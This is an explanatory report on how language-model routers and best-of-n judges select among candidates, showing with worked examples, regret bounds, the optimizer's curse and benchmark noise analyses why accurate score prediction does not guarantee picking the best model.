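# Predicting scores versus picking the best: why small errors change which candidate is selected

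## What is the difference between predicting scores and picking the best candidate?

Many automated systems choose among options by predicting a score for each one and taking the option with the highest score. Search engines order pages in roughly this way, and so do services that decide which language model should answer a user's question. Developers usually train and evaluate the predictor on how close its scores are to the true ones. But the user gets only the option with the highest predicted score, so a very accurate predictor can give the user the wrong option even when a poor predictor would give them the right one.

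### How a router chooses

Language models differ greatly in price and ability, and many questions don't need the most expensive one. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) write in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* that anyone running a single model must choose between a powerful one, which wastes money on simple factual questions, and a small one, which fails on problems that take several steps of reasoning. A *router* picks which language model answers each *query*, the input that some papers call a prompt. A *candidate* is any option a system selects from, which for a router means each model in the pool.

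Routing usually takes two steps. A predictor first gives each candidate model a score for the query, such as the probability that the model will answer it correctly. The router then sends the query to the model with the highest score. The scores are forecasts because they are computed before any model writes a response.

IRT-Router, one of the systems in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, bases its predictor on item response theory, a statistical framework used in educational testing. It estimates each model's ability, each query's difficulty, and how sharply each query separates strong models from weak ones. It uses these estimates to compute each model's probability of success, adjusts for cost, and picks the model with the highest result. EmbedLLM, another router in the survey, learns a short list of numbers describing each model and uses it to predict which models will answer a given query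 correctly.

Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, in *Doing More with Less*, a 2026 survey of routing, write the choice as a formula. For a query q, the router picks

arg max over M of s(q, M), subject to C(q, M) ≤ B,

where M runs over the candidates, s is the score, C is the cost of using that candidate and B is the budget. "Arg max" means the candidate at which the score is greatest, as opposed to the greatest score itself, and much of the trouble with score prediction comes from that small distinction. In a common variant the router subtracts a cost penalty before comparing, so that it maximises s(q, M) − λC(q, M), with λ setting how much quality the operator will give up to save money.

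Wang, White and colleagues (2026) analysed six commercial routers in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, vLLM, Not Diamond, Nadir and Orca. Not every router scores each candidate model separately. Cloudflare has a router in public beta that uses a classifier to score the request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, then chooses a model based on the result, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026).

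*Best-of-n selection* uses the same two steps, but after the answers have been produced. A system produces n answers to one query, a judge (often another language model) scores each one, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. Varangot-Reille and colleagues exclude this from their definition of routing because, they argue, it puts performance ahead of cost. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, points out that the judge must rank the answers to one query correctly, but its scores need not be correct in absolute terms.

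### What counts as the true score

Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) defines a model's true performance on a query as its expected result over repeated runs. A model that would answer a question correctly 82% of the time has a true score of 0.82 on it. Nobody can observe this score directly, because a benchmark records only one run or a few, and a single run on a right-or-wrong question scores either 1 or 0.

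Researchers often compare a router or a judge with an *oracle*, an ideal selector that chooses using the recorded outcome of every candidate. No real system can do this, but the oracle's result is the best that any selector could have achieved on those records. Papers define the term differently. *The Capability Frontier* uses an oracle that selects by each model's true expected performance. When the records are noisy, this oracle can choose a different model from one that selects by the outcome of a single run.

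### Three candidates and two predictors

The standard way to train the predictor is *pointwise prediction*, in which the model learns to predict each candidate's score separately. In *pairwise training*, the model learns to predict which of two candidates is better. In *listwise training*, it learns to rank the whole set.

Pointwise predictors commonly learn by minimising the *mean squared error*, which is the average of the squared differences between the candidates' predicted and true scores. Squaring gives large errors much more weight than small ones, so an error of 0.2 counts four times as much as an error of 0.1. It also removes the sign, so a score that is 0.01 too high counts the same as one that is 0.01 too low.

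The sign matters. Suppose three candidates have true scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.60 on a query, and two predictors score them as follows.

| | True score | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Mean squared error | | 0.00007 | 0.078 |
| Selected candidate | | 2 | 1 |
| Regret | | 0.01 | 0 |

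Predictor A is off by 0.01 on each of the first two candidates and exactly right on the third. Its mean squared error is (0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0) / 3, or about 0.00007. Predictor B is off by 0.22, 0.31 and 0.30, so its mean squared error is (0.0484 + 0.0961 + 0.0900) / 3, or about 0.078. B's error is more than a thousand times larger than A's, yet B selects candidate 1, the best of the three, and A selects candidate 2.

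This happens because the first two candidates are so close. The *margin* of a query is the true difference in score between its best and second-best candidates, and here it is 0.01. Predictor A scores the best candidate slightly too low and the runner-up slightly too high, which reverses their order. A *flip* occurs when prediction error changes which candidate the system selects. A query is a *near-tie* if its leading candidates differ by no more than a stated tolerance. This query is a near-tie at a tolerance of 0.02 but not at 0.005, so the label means little without the tolerance.

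There are two natural ways to measure A's mistake. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of queries on which the system selects the truly best candidate. A scores zero on this query, just as it would have if it had chosen candidate 3. *Regret* is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the selected one. B's regret is zero. A's is only 0.82 − 0.81 = 0.01, because the candidate it wrongly chose is almost as good as the best one. If A had chosen candidate 3, its regret would have been 0.22.

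Wrong picks can lose more quality when one answer is much better than the rest. Landesberg gives the example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and a judge that gives all four the same top score. The system then has to choose at random, so the quality of its pick averages about 0.74, which is a regret of about 0.16 compared with the best answer.

The table is easy to overinterpret. Most of B's error is a shift shared by all three candidates. On average B scores them 0.28 too low, which accounts for about 98% of its mean squared error. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which one is highest, so this part of the error doesn't affect the choice. The remaining error is still about 24 times A's whole error, but it happens to help by widening the gap between the first two candidates from 0.01 to 0.10.

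On another query, B's errors could be the same size but in the opposite direction. They could rank candidate 3 first, though its true score is 0.22 below the best, whereas errors as small as A's could never do so. One query can't show that B is the better predictor to deploy, and B may well be worse over many queries. The example shows only that a lower mean squared error does not guarantee a better choice.

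### When the size of the score matters

Some uses of a score require the number itself to be right. An operator who wants to know how good the whole pool is on this query would average the three scores. The true average is 0.743. Predictor A also gives 0.743, because its two errors cancel, while B gives 0.467. Accuracy also matters for averages over many queries. Someone who reports that a model answers 82% of customers' questions correctly can't get that figure from a predictor that ranks models perfectly but scores them all far too low. Landesberg similarly allows that a judge's overall agreement with reference scores can be a suitable measure for comparing models over many prompts, even though it can mislead about the choice within one query.

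When candidates differ in cost, the size of the predicted scores matters even for a single choice. If candidate 1 in the table is more expensive than the other two, and the rule with λ gives it an extra penalty of 0.05, its true value falls to 0.77 and candidate 2, at 0.81, becomes the right choice. Predictor A, which chose wrongly without the penalty, now chooses correctly with the same predictions, scoring candidate 1 at 0.76 and candidate 2 at 0.82. Predictor B, which chose correctly before, still picks candidate 1, at 0.55 against 0.50, because it exaggerates how much better candidate 1 is, and so loses 0.04 in true value.

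So only the order matters for the final quantities that the router compares. But when the router subtracts a price from each raw score to get those quantities, the gaps between the raw scores must be about right, not just their order. Wang and colleagues note that when the predictions are accurate, the rule with λ gives the best expected accuracy for a given expected cost, which is a reasonable argument for training predictors to be accurate.

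### The mismatch claim

In February 2026, Guannan Lai and Han-Jia Ye of Nanjing University described a failure in existing routers that they named routing collapse. *When Routing Collapses* (2026) reports that as the user's budget grows, routers come to send queries to the most capable and most expensive model by default, even when a cheaper one would do. Lai and Ye attributed this to an *objective-decision mismatch*. Many routers learn to predict each model's score, but choosing a model requires comparing the candidates, so "small prediction errors can flip relative orderings and trigger suboptimal selections". They proposed a router that learns the ranking of the models directly.

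Predictor A shows that such a flip is possible, but experiments would have to show whether flips explain what goes wrong in real routers. For that to be true, close calls would have to be common, and the flips would have to lose more than the 0.01 that A lost. Training on order should also reduce the damage if the mismatch is the cause.

Measuring "damage" by answer quality alone would leave out the waste that Lai and Ye set out to explain. When a cheap model and an expensive one would both answer correctly, sending the query to the expensive one causes zero regret in quality, and the only loss is money.

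Routing collapse also involves a consistent bias towards the expensive model. Small, unbiased errors should push close calls towards the cheaper model about as often as away from it. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), a later version of the paper, acknowledges that ambiguity between close candidates does not explain the pattern by itself.

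## When does a prediction error change the selection, and what does it cost?

Predictor A put the wrong candidate first but lost only 0.01. The loss from such a flip depends on how large the errors are relative to the margin. With two candidates, we can derive the exact condition for a flip and, with one assumption about the errors, the average loss.

### The flip condition

Call the better candidate the leader and the other the runner-up, and let D be the margin between their true scores. Let e₁ be the error on the leader, meaning its predicted score minus its true score, and let e₂ be the error on the runner-up. The leader's predicted lead is then D + e₁ − e₂. The system picks the runner-up when this is negative, which means

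e₂ − e₁ > D.

A predictor selects the runner-up over the leader only if it overrates the runner-up, relative to the leader, by more than the margin between them. The margin was 0.01, and Predictor A overrated the runner-up by 0.02 relative to the leader, so the choice changed.

To get a probability, assume that each error follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The two errors have correlation ρ, which is near 1 if the predictor tends to overrate or underrate both candidates together. The variance of e₂ − e₁ is then 2σ²(1 − ρ), so its standard deviation is

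s = σ√(2(1 − ρ)),

and the probability of a flip is Φ(−D/s), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. If D is tiny compared with s, the choice is close to a coin toss. If D is twice s, the wrong candidate wins about 2% of the time.

The table gives results for σ = 0.05. Expected regret is the flip probability multiplied by the margin D, because a flip between two candidates loses exactly that margin.

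| Margin D | Flip probability, ρ = 0 | Flip probability, ρ = 0.9 | Expected regret, ρ = 0 | Expected regret, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 33% | 0.0044 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 1.3% | 0.0120 | 0.0006 |
| 0.10 | 7.9% | 0.0004% | 0.0079 | less than 0.000001 |

The predictors with ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9 have the same mean squared error, 0.0025, but at a margin of 0.10 the first flips about 8 choices in a hundred and the second about 4 in a million. Each candidate's error can be treated as the sum of a part shared by both candidates and a part of its own. For instance, a router that underestimates a question's difficulty will overrate every model on it. When ρ is 0.9, the shared part accounts for nine-tenths of the error variance, and it cancels when the router compares the candidates.

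Tan and Frazier (2024) make the same point about training in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*. A model with limited flexibility, trained to reduce mean squared error, may learn to track shifts that affect every option equally and get worse at telling the options apart.

All this assumes the errors average zero. A constant bias towards the runner-up would in effect shrink the margin by the size of the bias.

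### Which margins cost the most

Expected regret, D·Φ(−D/s), is zero at a margin of zero, where half the choices flip but nothing is lost. It is also close to zero at very large margins, where almost nothing flips. The peak lies between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Φ(−D/s) = (D/s)·φ(D/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The solution is D ≈ 0.75s. At that margin about 23% of choices flip, and the expected regret is about 0.17s. With σ = 0.05 and independent errors, the costliest margin is about 0.053 and the expected loss there is 0.012.

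So the closest calls flip most often, but moderate margins cost most. Imagine a workload in which every margin between 0 and 0.5 is equally common, with independent errors and σ = 0.05 again. About 5.6% of choices would flip, for an average regret of 0.0025. Queries with margins below 0.01 would produce 17% of the flips but only 2% of the lost quality. (How often small margins occur in practice is a matter for data.)

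Flips can therefore be frequent but cause little loss. Similarly, *The Routing Plateau* (2026), which compares real routers, reports that top routers can disagree on up to 70% of queries even though the median gap in their accuracy is only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Individual changes could still matter, though. One router solves queries that another misses about as often as the reverse, so fairly large wins and losses could be cancelling out.

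### How bad it can get

The averages above depend on the normal curve. Two bounds hold without it, and for any number of candidates.

Let v be a candidate's true score, p its predicted score and ε the largest error, in either direction, on any candidate for the query. The regret can be split into three pieces:

v(best) − v(selected) = [v(best) − p(best)] + [p(best) − p(selected)] + [p(selected) − v(selected)].

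The outer brackets are prediction errors, so neither is more than ε. The middle bracket can't be positive, because the system selected the candidate with the highest prediction. Regret is therefore at most 2ε. Predictor A's largest error is 0.01, so its regret on this query can't exceed 0.02, however many candidates it scores, as long as no error is larger than 0.01.

Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025) warn in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* that small errors near a decision boundary can flip the chosen action and lead to large regret. They are writing about larger problems, such as matching workers to jobs or finding the shortest path, where the value of one decision is the sum of many predicted values. In a choice between two routes of 100 road segments each, errors of 0.01 per segment could add up to an error of 1 on each route, and so to a loss of 2. A router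 that picks one model per query by predicted quality can't incur large regret if the errors are small on every candidate.

Landesberg's judge, which gave four answers the same top score and lost 0.16 on average, is also consistent with the bound. A judge that gives the same score to answers of quality 0.90 and 0.68 must be wrong by at least 0.11 about one of them, which isn't a small error.

Developers usually report an average error, not the largest one, so a bound based on mean squared error is more useful to them. Beygelzimer, Daumé and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Reductions that Really Work*, derive one for classifiers that estimate the probability of each class and pick the highest. The argument carries over directly. Suppose a mistake costs regret r. The selected candidate is truly worse by r, yet its prediction is at least as high as the best candidate's, so the errors on these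 two must add up to at least r. The sum of their squares is smallest when each error is r/2, so that the two predictions meet at the midpoint between the true scores. If the predictor is exactly right about everything else, the squared errors sum to r²/2. Dividing by K candidates gives a mean squared error (MSE) of r²/(2K). No mistake of size r is possible with less, so

regret ≤ √(2K·MSE).

The same inequality holds between the averages of regret and MSE over many queries, because the square root is a concave function.

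The bound on regret grows with the number of candidates because the average error can stay low even when two predictions are bad, as long as many others are good. With a root mean squared error of 0.05, regret can reach 0.10 with two candidates and 0.23 with eleven. A predictor could reach the bound, but a typical one is unlikely to, because all its error would have to fall on the best candidate and the one selected, in exactly the wrong directions. With two candidates and independent normal errors, the largest expected regret was 0.012, about an eighth of the bound.

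Beygelzimer and colleagues dislike the square root, which makes the guarantee only ten times better when the MSE becomes a hundred times smaller. Still, the guarantee ensures that regret falls to zero as the scores become exact, which isn't true of every way to train a selector. They give an example with three classes, which works with, for instance, true probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. If a separate yes-or-no classifier handles each class, the best answer for every class is "no", and the system has to guess. Predicting the probabilities and taking the largest gives the right class.

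### Large errors can be harmless

Predictor B chose correctly despite its large errors, so a high MSE does not imply any regret. B's MSE gives an upper bound of 0.68 on its regret, which is actually zero. Without the shift shared by all three candidates, the bound would be about 0.10.

Qian and Murphy (2011), in *Performance guarantees for individualized treatment rules*, prove a bound of this kind for doctors choosing among treatments. They separate a patient's average response from the treatment effect, which is how much better or worse each treatment does than that average. Their bound depends only on errors in the treatment effect. They add that the reverse inequality is impossible, because many score functions lead to the same choices.

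Their example has two treatments and one patient characteristic, X, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Treatment 1 has an average response of (X − 1/3)², and treatment 2 has the negative of that, so treatment 1 is never worse. An analyst fits a straight line in X to the treatment effect by least squares and gets 4/9 − (2/3)X, which is negative when X is above 2/3. The analyst would therefore give the wrong treatment to one patient in six, and the average response would fall from 36/81 to 29/81. A flat line at 4/9 would choose correctly for everyone, although its squared error is about 2.7 times as large.

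Where the fitted line picks the wrong treatment, the true difference between the treatments is between 0.22 and 0.89, so these are not near-ties. The only exact tie is at X = 1/3, where the line still favours the right treatment. The line goes wrong further out because it can't follow the curve. So when the model is too simple for the scores it has to predict, least squares can pick a worse rule than another available to it, even with unlimited data. Qian and Murphy respond by using a richer model and controlling overfitting with a penalty.

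### The margin condition

The bound of 2ε allows for a loss of that size on every query. For this to happen, every margin would have to be small enough to flip and large enough to hurt. The *margin condition* is an assumption that limits how many queries are close:

P(0 < D ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

The constants C and α describe the workload. Every workload satisfies the condition at α = 0 and C = 1. At α = 1, the limit on near-ties is proportional to the tolerance t. A larger α makes near-ties rarer still.

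Suppose no error on any query exceeds ε. A flip requires a margin of at most 2ε, so the share of flips is at most C(2ε)^α. With two candidates each flip loses at most 2ε, and so does each wrong choice among many. Average regret is therefore at most

2ε · C(2ε)^α = C(2ε)^(1+α).

One factor of ε comes from each flip adding little regret, and the rest comes from flips being rare. The workload with evenly spread margins has α = 1, so halving its errors would halve the share of flips, from 5.6% to 2.8%, and cut average regret to a quarter, from 0.0025 to about 0.0006.

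If two candidates tie for best, the ordinary margin is zero, but the system could still pick a third that is slightly worse. Qian and Murphy avoid this problem by measuring the margin from the best score to the highest score strictly below it.

In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) used the margin condition to settle a question close to the one about routers. A plug-in classifier estimates the probability that an item belongs to a class, then picks the likelier of two classes. The main alternative searches directly for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Audibert and Tsybakov proved that, under the margin condition, the extra mistakes of a plug-in classifier can shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. This contradicted earlier work suggesting that plug-in classifiers generally learn more slowly.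 They add that earlier comparisons made different assumptions for the two methods, some about how smoothly the probabilities vary and others about the shape of the boundary between classes, and that these assumptions matter more than the choice of method.

That is a good reason to doubt that predicting scores first is inherently a handicap. But these results concern rates of learning as data accumulate, for probabilities that vary smoothly. They don't show which method would do better for a given router with the data it has.

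We also can't assume that α is large. If the probability of a class changes smoothly from above one half to below it, it has to pass through values near one half. Audibert and Tsybakov show that for smooth enough probabilities, α can't be greater than 1 when this crossing happens in a region well covered by the data. Something similar should hold for a router. If one model's advantage over another gradually becomes a disadvantage between one kind of query and another, and users also send queries of the kinds in between, some of those will be near-ties.

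The same effect occurs in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions work best. An agent may estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand (2011) set out to explain why such agents often perform almost perfectly while their estimates are still far from right. The *action gap* is the difference in true value between two actions, which is the same as the margin. Farahmand's slides use food as an example. Choosing between cheesecake and broccoli doesn't require exact values because the gap is large, and choosing wrongly between cheesecake and a Welsh fruit loaf loses little because the gap is small.

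Farahmand tested this on a simulated walk along a chain of 500 positions, repeatedly updating the estimated values. The largest error in the estimates fell by about 5% with each update, while the loss in performance fell by about 9%. Small action gaps were very rare in this problem. The proof covers only two actions, and the bound includes an extra factor because one bad action can lead the agent into worse situations later. This doesn't apply to a router, which makes only a single choice.

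The margin condition helps less when error is measured by mean squared error instead of the largest error, because the mean can be low despite large errors on a few queries. Audibert and Tsybakov's bound, which Qian and Murphy extend to several treatments, limits regret to a constant times MSE^((1+α)/(2+α)). The exponent is 1/2 when α = 0, the same square root as before, and rises only to 2/3 when α = 1.

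The guarantee is much stronger when every query's margin is either zero or at least some value t₀. Errors smaller than t₀/2 then cause no regret. Larger errors can, and any regret they cause on a query is at least t₀. Combining this with the earlier bound gives a regret of at most 2K·MSE/t₀. This bound has no square root, so making the MSE a hundred times smaller makes the bound a hundred times smaller.

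### More candidates and uneven errors

With more than two candidates, the best one is selected only if its estimate is higher than every rival's. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, worked through a case with three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimates have independent normal errors. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the best option is selected 73% of the time. The formula for two candidates gives 76%, so the distant third option makes little difference. At a spacing of 0.4 standard deviations, the best option is selected only 50% of the time, compared with 61% against a single rival.

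Prediction errors are more likely to change the selection when the leader has several close rivals. With σ = 0.05, independent errors and a single rival 0.05 behind the leader, the wrong candidate is selected 24% of the time and the expected regret is 0.012. With ten rivals, all 0.05 behind, one of them is selected about 68% of the time and the expected regret rises to 0.034. The margin is the same in both cases, so to judge how risky a choice is, an operator also needs to know how many candidates are just below the top.

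Errors may also be larger for some candidates than for others. A router might have thousands of past results for an established model and very few for a new one. If the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the formula for two candidates still works with

s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Two equally good candidates each win half the time, even if one has a much noisier score. This stops being true with three. Suppose three candidates are equally good, two have almost exact scores and the third has a very noisy one. The noisy score will be above both of the others about half the time, so that candidate wins half the choices instead of a third. It gains from its lucky errors, while its unlucky ones cost it nothing more than coming last. (Lai and colleagues checked whether this explains why routers favour expensive models, and found that it was not the main cause.)

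### The optimizer's curse

The winner's predicted score also tends to be too high, even when every prediction is right on average, because a candidate is more likely to win when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse*.

The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives it in two inequalities, which in the notation used above are

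p(selected) − v(selected) ≥ p(selected) − v(best) ≥ p(best) − v(best).

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true score than the best one, and the right inequality holds because no candidate has a higher predicted score than the selected one. If predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, the amount by which the selected candidate's predicted score exceeds its true score, therefore averages zero or more.

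The effect grows with the number of candidates. Smith and Winkler calculated it for equally good candidates with independent errors, and Ben-Haim reproduces their results. The winner's score is too high by an average of 0.56σ with two candidates, 0.85σ with three and 1.54σ with ten. If σ = 0.05 and each of ten models would succeed 80% of the time, the router would predict, on average, a success rate of nearly 88% for the model it picked.

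Errors shared by all the candidates reduce the curse, just as they reduce flips. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because the system picks a high estimate whenever there is one. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average.

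Overrating the winner is different from choosing badly. When all candidates are equally good, the overestimate is at its largest and the regret is zero. As the gaps between candidates widen, the overestimate shrinks, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They published a correction in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, where the original paper gave 0.22. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the best option wins 92% of the time, but the winner's score is still too high by 0.21 on average.

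So an operator shouldn't report the selected models' average score as the router's expected quality. Best-of-n selection has the same problem, because generating more answers gives the judge more chances to overrate one.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior estimate made before seeing the score. This lowers high scores, especially noisier ones. If the prior is right, the winner's adjusted score is no longer too high on average. When all the scores are equally noisy and share the same prior, the adjustment preserves their order, so it corrects the forecast without changing the selection.

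When predictions are unequally noisy, adjusting for the noise can change which candidate is selected. Suppose models usually score around 0.70 on one type of query, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A new model has a predicted score of 0.85 with an error of 0.10, and an established one has 0.82 with an error of 0.03. The new model has the higher raw score. With normal errors and a normal prior, the adjusted scores are about 0.78 for the new model and 0.81 for the established one, so the established model ranks first.

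Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate it from the whole collection of options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this method, as did the blogger's paper on a similar problem a year later. A router's operator could do the same with past results from the models in the pool, though the estimated prior might be wrong for a model unlike any of them.

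## How often are candidates nearly tied, and can the data tell them apart?

Small errors change the selection only when the leading candidates are close, so the damage they do depends on how many queries have near-ties. Lai and colleagues counted these queries in four routing benchmarks, which are collections of queries with a recorded score and cost for each model's answer. The counts depend heavily on how a benchmark grades answers.

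### Near-ties on a continuous scale

One of the four, MixInstruct, scores answers on a continuous scale. On about 80% of its queries, the recorded scores of the two best models within the budget differ by at most 0.05. A predictor can put any of these pairs in the wrong order by underestimating the better model and overestimating the other, each by slightly more than 0.025.

Lai and colleagues also counted the queries on which a router could waste money without losing quality. These are queries where at least two affordable models with different costs score within a set tolerance of the best, so their share depends on the tolerance. For MixInstruct, which has no reliable prices, they used model size in place of cost.

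| Tolerance | Share of MixInstruct queries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.0025 | 8.1% |
| 0.005 | 14.2% |
| 0.01 | 25.7% |
| 0.02 | 44.4% |

Lai and colleagues used 0.005 for their main analysis, which gives 14.2%. This doesn't conflict with the 80%, because a query whose top two candidates are 0.04 apart counts only towards the 80%. A modest error could swap those candidates, but the swap would lose some quality.

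For tolerances above zero, doubling the tolerance multiplies the share by 1.7 to 1.8. In the margin condition, this corresponds to an α of about 0.8 over this range. If the recorded scores were the true ones, halving a predictor's largest error would then cut the bound on average regret by about 70%.

### Why right-or-wrong grading creates exact ties

The results are very different on the other three benchmarks, which mostly grade answers as right or wrong. Even with a tolerance of zero, 94.7% of queries on RouterBench have equally good models at different costs, as do 93.2% on MMR-Bench, which includes images, and 97.0% on RouterEval, which has a larger pool of models.

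When every score is either 1 or 0, a single model is the best only if it is right and all the others are wrong. Otherwise at least two models tie for best. If every model fails, they all tie at zero, and Lai and colleagues count those queries as ties too. RouterBench has 11 models, so it isn't surprising that only about one query in twenty has a single best model.

But these are ties between recorded grades, and the true scores may be far apart. Suppose one model would answer a query correctly 95% of the time and another 55% of the time. On a single run, both will be right with probability 0.95 × 0.55, or about 52%, and the benchmark will record a tie despite the true margin of 0.40. Conversely, two models that each succeed half the time will get different grades on half of all runs, although neither is better. One right-or-wrong grade per model is therefore not enough to estimate how common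 near-ties are in the true scores.

### What changes when the same models answer again

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) had 14 models answer the same 294 questions twice. The questions covered seven kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and knowledge, in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee kept everything the same between runs, including the random seed, and set the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. The grade still changed for 221 of the 4,116 model-question pairs, or 5.37%.

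Coding accounted for 73 of the changes, and mathematics accounted for one. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its grade on 32 questions and Gemini 3.7 Flash on none.

Between runs, 115 answers went from right to wrong and 106 from wrong to right, so the totals changed much less than the individual grades. An average model's grade changed on about 16 questions. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the change in the model's total has a standard deviation of about √16, or 4 questions. The difference between two such models on one run has the same standard deviation, so a lead of a few questions is weak evidence that one model is better. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 tied at 249 correct answers on the first run, but on the second, Opus had 252 and Fable 244.

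The scoring rule also affects which model ranks first. Lee compared ten ways of scoring the same answers, and five different models ranked first under at least one of them. Some rules used one run, and others required a model to be right in both runs. Some excluded answers that hit the length limit or that the grading program couldn't read, and three scored one language at a time. Under five of the ten rules, the top model was tied or led by a single question.

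Two of the winners show how a rule can favour a model. Qwen3.7 Plus hit the length limit more often than any other model, so leaving out those answers moved it into first place. Gemini 3.7 Flash got the same grades in both runs, so it lost nothing when a model had to be right twice. Under that rule, with every answer counted, it finished one question behind Opus, 244 to 245. It came first when Lee also excluded unreadable answers.

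Lee treats differences in accuracy of up to 5.37%, or about 16 questions, as unresolved. This threshold is very cautious because it compares a difference between totals with a count of individual changes, most of which cancel out. The leads are still small by the less strict standard of about 4 questions. The largest lead between two models graded on the same questions was the 8 questions separating Opus and Fable on the second run, and those two tied on the first. Researchers often measure a router's gain against the best single model in the pool, so a router that beats that model by three questions in 294 may not be better.

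Rewording a question can also change a model's grade. *Label Uncertainty in LLM Routing* (2026) found that a query may seem suitable for a small model on one run, but not when the query is reworded or another answer is sampled. The paper's remedy was to grade each model over several wordings and samples and train the router on the combined results. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this reduced regret compared with training on single grades.

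### How many runs would settle one query

Suppose two models have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 on a query. After one run of each, the better model is ahead with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% and behind with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. They tie the other 50% of the time. Even after ten runs of each, the better model is ahead only 59% of the time, behind 25% of the time and tied 16% of the time.

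To find how many runs would put the better model ahead with 95% probability, note that a single right-or-wrong result has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the first model and 0.25 for the second. After n independent runs of each, the difference between their observed success rates has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.49/n. A normal variable is above zero 95% of the time if its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so

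n = 1.645² × 0.49 / 0.1² ≈ 133.

Closer candidates need far more runs, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the margin. Candidates 1 and 2 in this report's first table had true scores of 0.82 and 0.81. Separating them to the same standard would take about 8,200 runs of each for a single query.

No benchmark comes near that, but a router can learn without it. One grade is a very noisy measurement of a model's success rate, but it is right on average, and a predictor trained on thousands of similar queries can average out much of the noise. The noise doesn't average out when someone takes the highest of several grades on the same query, which is how researchers usually calculate the oracle.

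### The inflated oracle

Suppose two models each answer a query correctly half the time, independently of each other. On a single run, at least one of them is right with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so an oracle that picks a model after seeing which answers are correct will score 75% on average. A router has to choose before either model answers, so its expected score is 50% whichever model it picks.

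If model m has success rate p(m) and the models' results are independent, the expected single-run oracle is

1 − ∏(1 − p(m)),

where the product runs over all the models. The best that a router can expect is the largest p(m). The difference grows quickly when a pool has many unreliable models. Chen (2026), in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, gives the example of ten models that each succeed 10% of the time. The single-run oracle reaches 65%, and no router can expect more than 10%.

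This is the optimizer's curse again, with the oracle selecting on noisy grades instead of noisy predictions. A router's measured accuracy doesn't have this bias if it chose without seeing the grades, so all of the inflation in the oracle's accuracy is added to the gap between the two. Many papers present that gap as room for improvement.

Best-of-n selection with a perfect judge can gain the extra 25 points that a router can't, because it checks answers after producing them. In the first example, it could run both models and keep a correct answer whenever there was one, which would give it the full 75%. It would do equally well by running one of the models twice. Chen proves a general version of this for independent runs: if a perfect judge picks from as many answers by the best model as there are models in the pool, the result is at least as good as the single-run oracle.

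*LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and more than 400,000 recorded results, attributes the gap mainly to "model-recall failures", in which a router doesn't select a model that had the right answer. Chen points out that the benchmark's oracle uses one answer from each model, sampled at a temperature of 0.2, and counts a query as solvable if any of the 33 is right. Some of the models that routers failed to "recall" may therefore have been right by chance. It's impossible to tell how many from the published records, which contain only one run.

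Chen therefore ran each of 11 open models 30 times on every query in three benchmarks, GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (a subset of GPQA). The "reproducible ceiling" is the highest success rate that any model achieved on a query in its 30 runs, averaged over all queries.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.960 | 0.773 | 0.506 |
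| Reproducible ceiling | 0.989 | 0.837 | 0.878 |
| Expected single-run oracle | 0.993 | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Share of the gap due to noise | 12% | 36% | 13% |

Single-run noise accounts for less than half of the gap between the best single model and the oracle on all three benchmarks. Its share depends on the score the gap is measured from as well as on the amount of noise. GPQA-Diamond has the most inflation, at 5.6 points, but a low noise share because its best single model is far below the oracle. On MATH-500, a simple learned router scored 0.754, worse than the best single model. Measured from that router, the gap is wider, so the noise share falls to 31% even though the inflation is the same.

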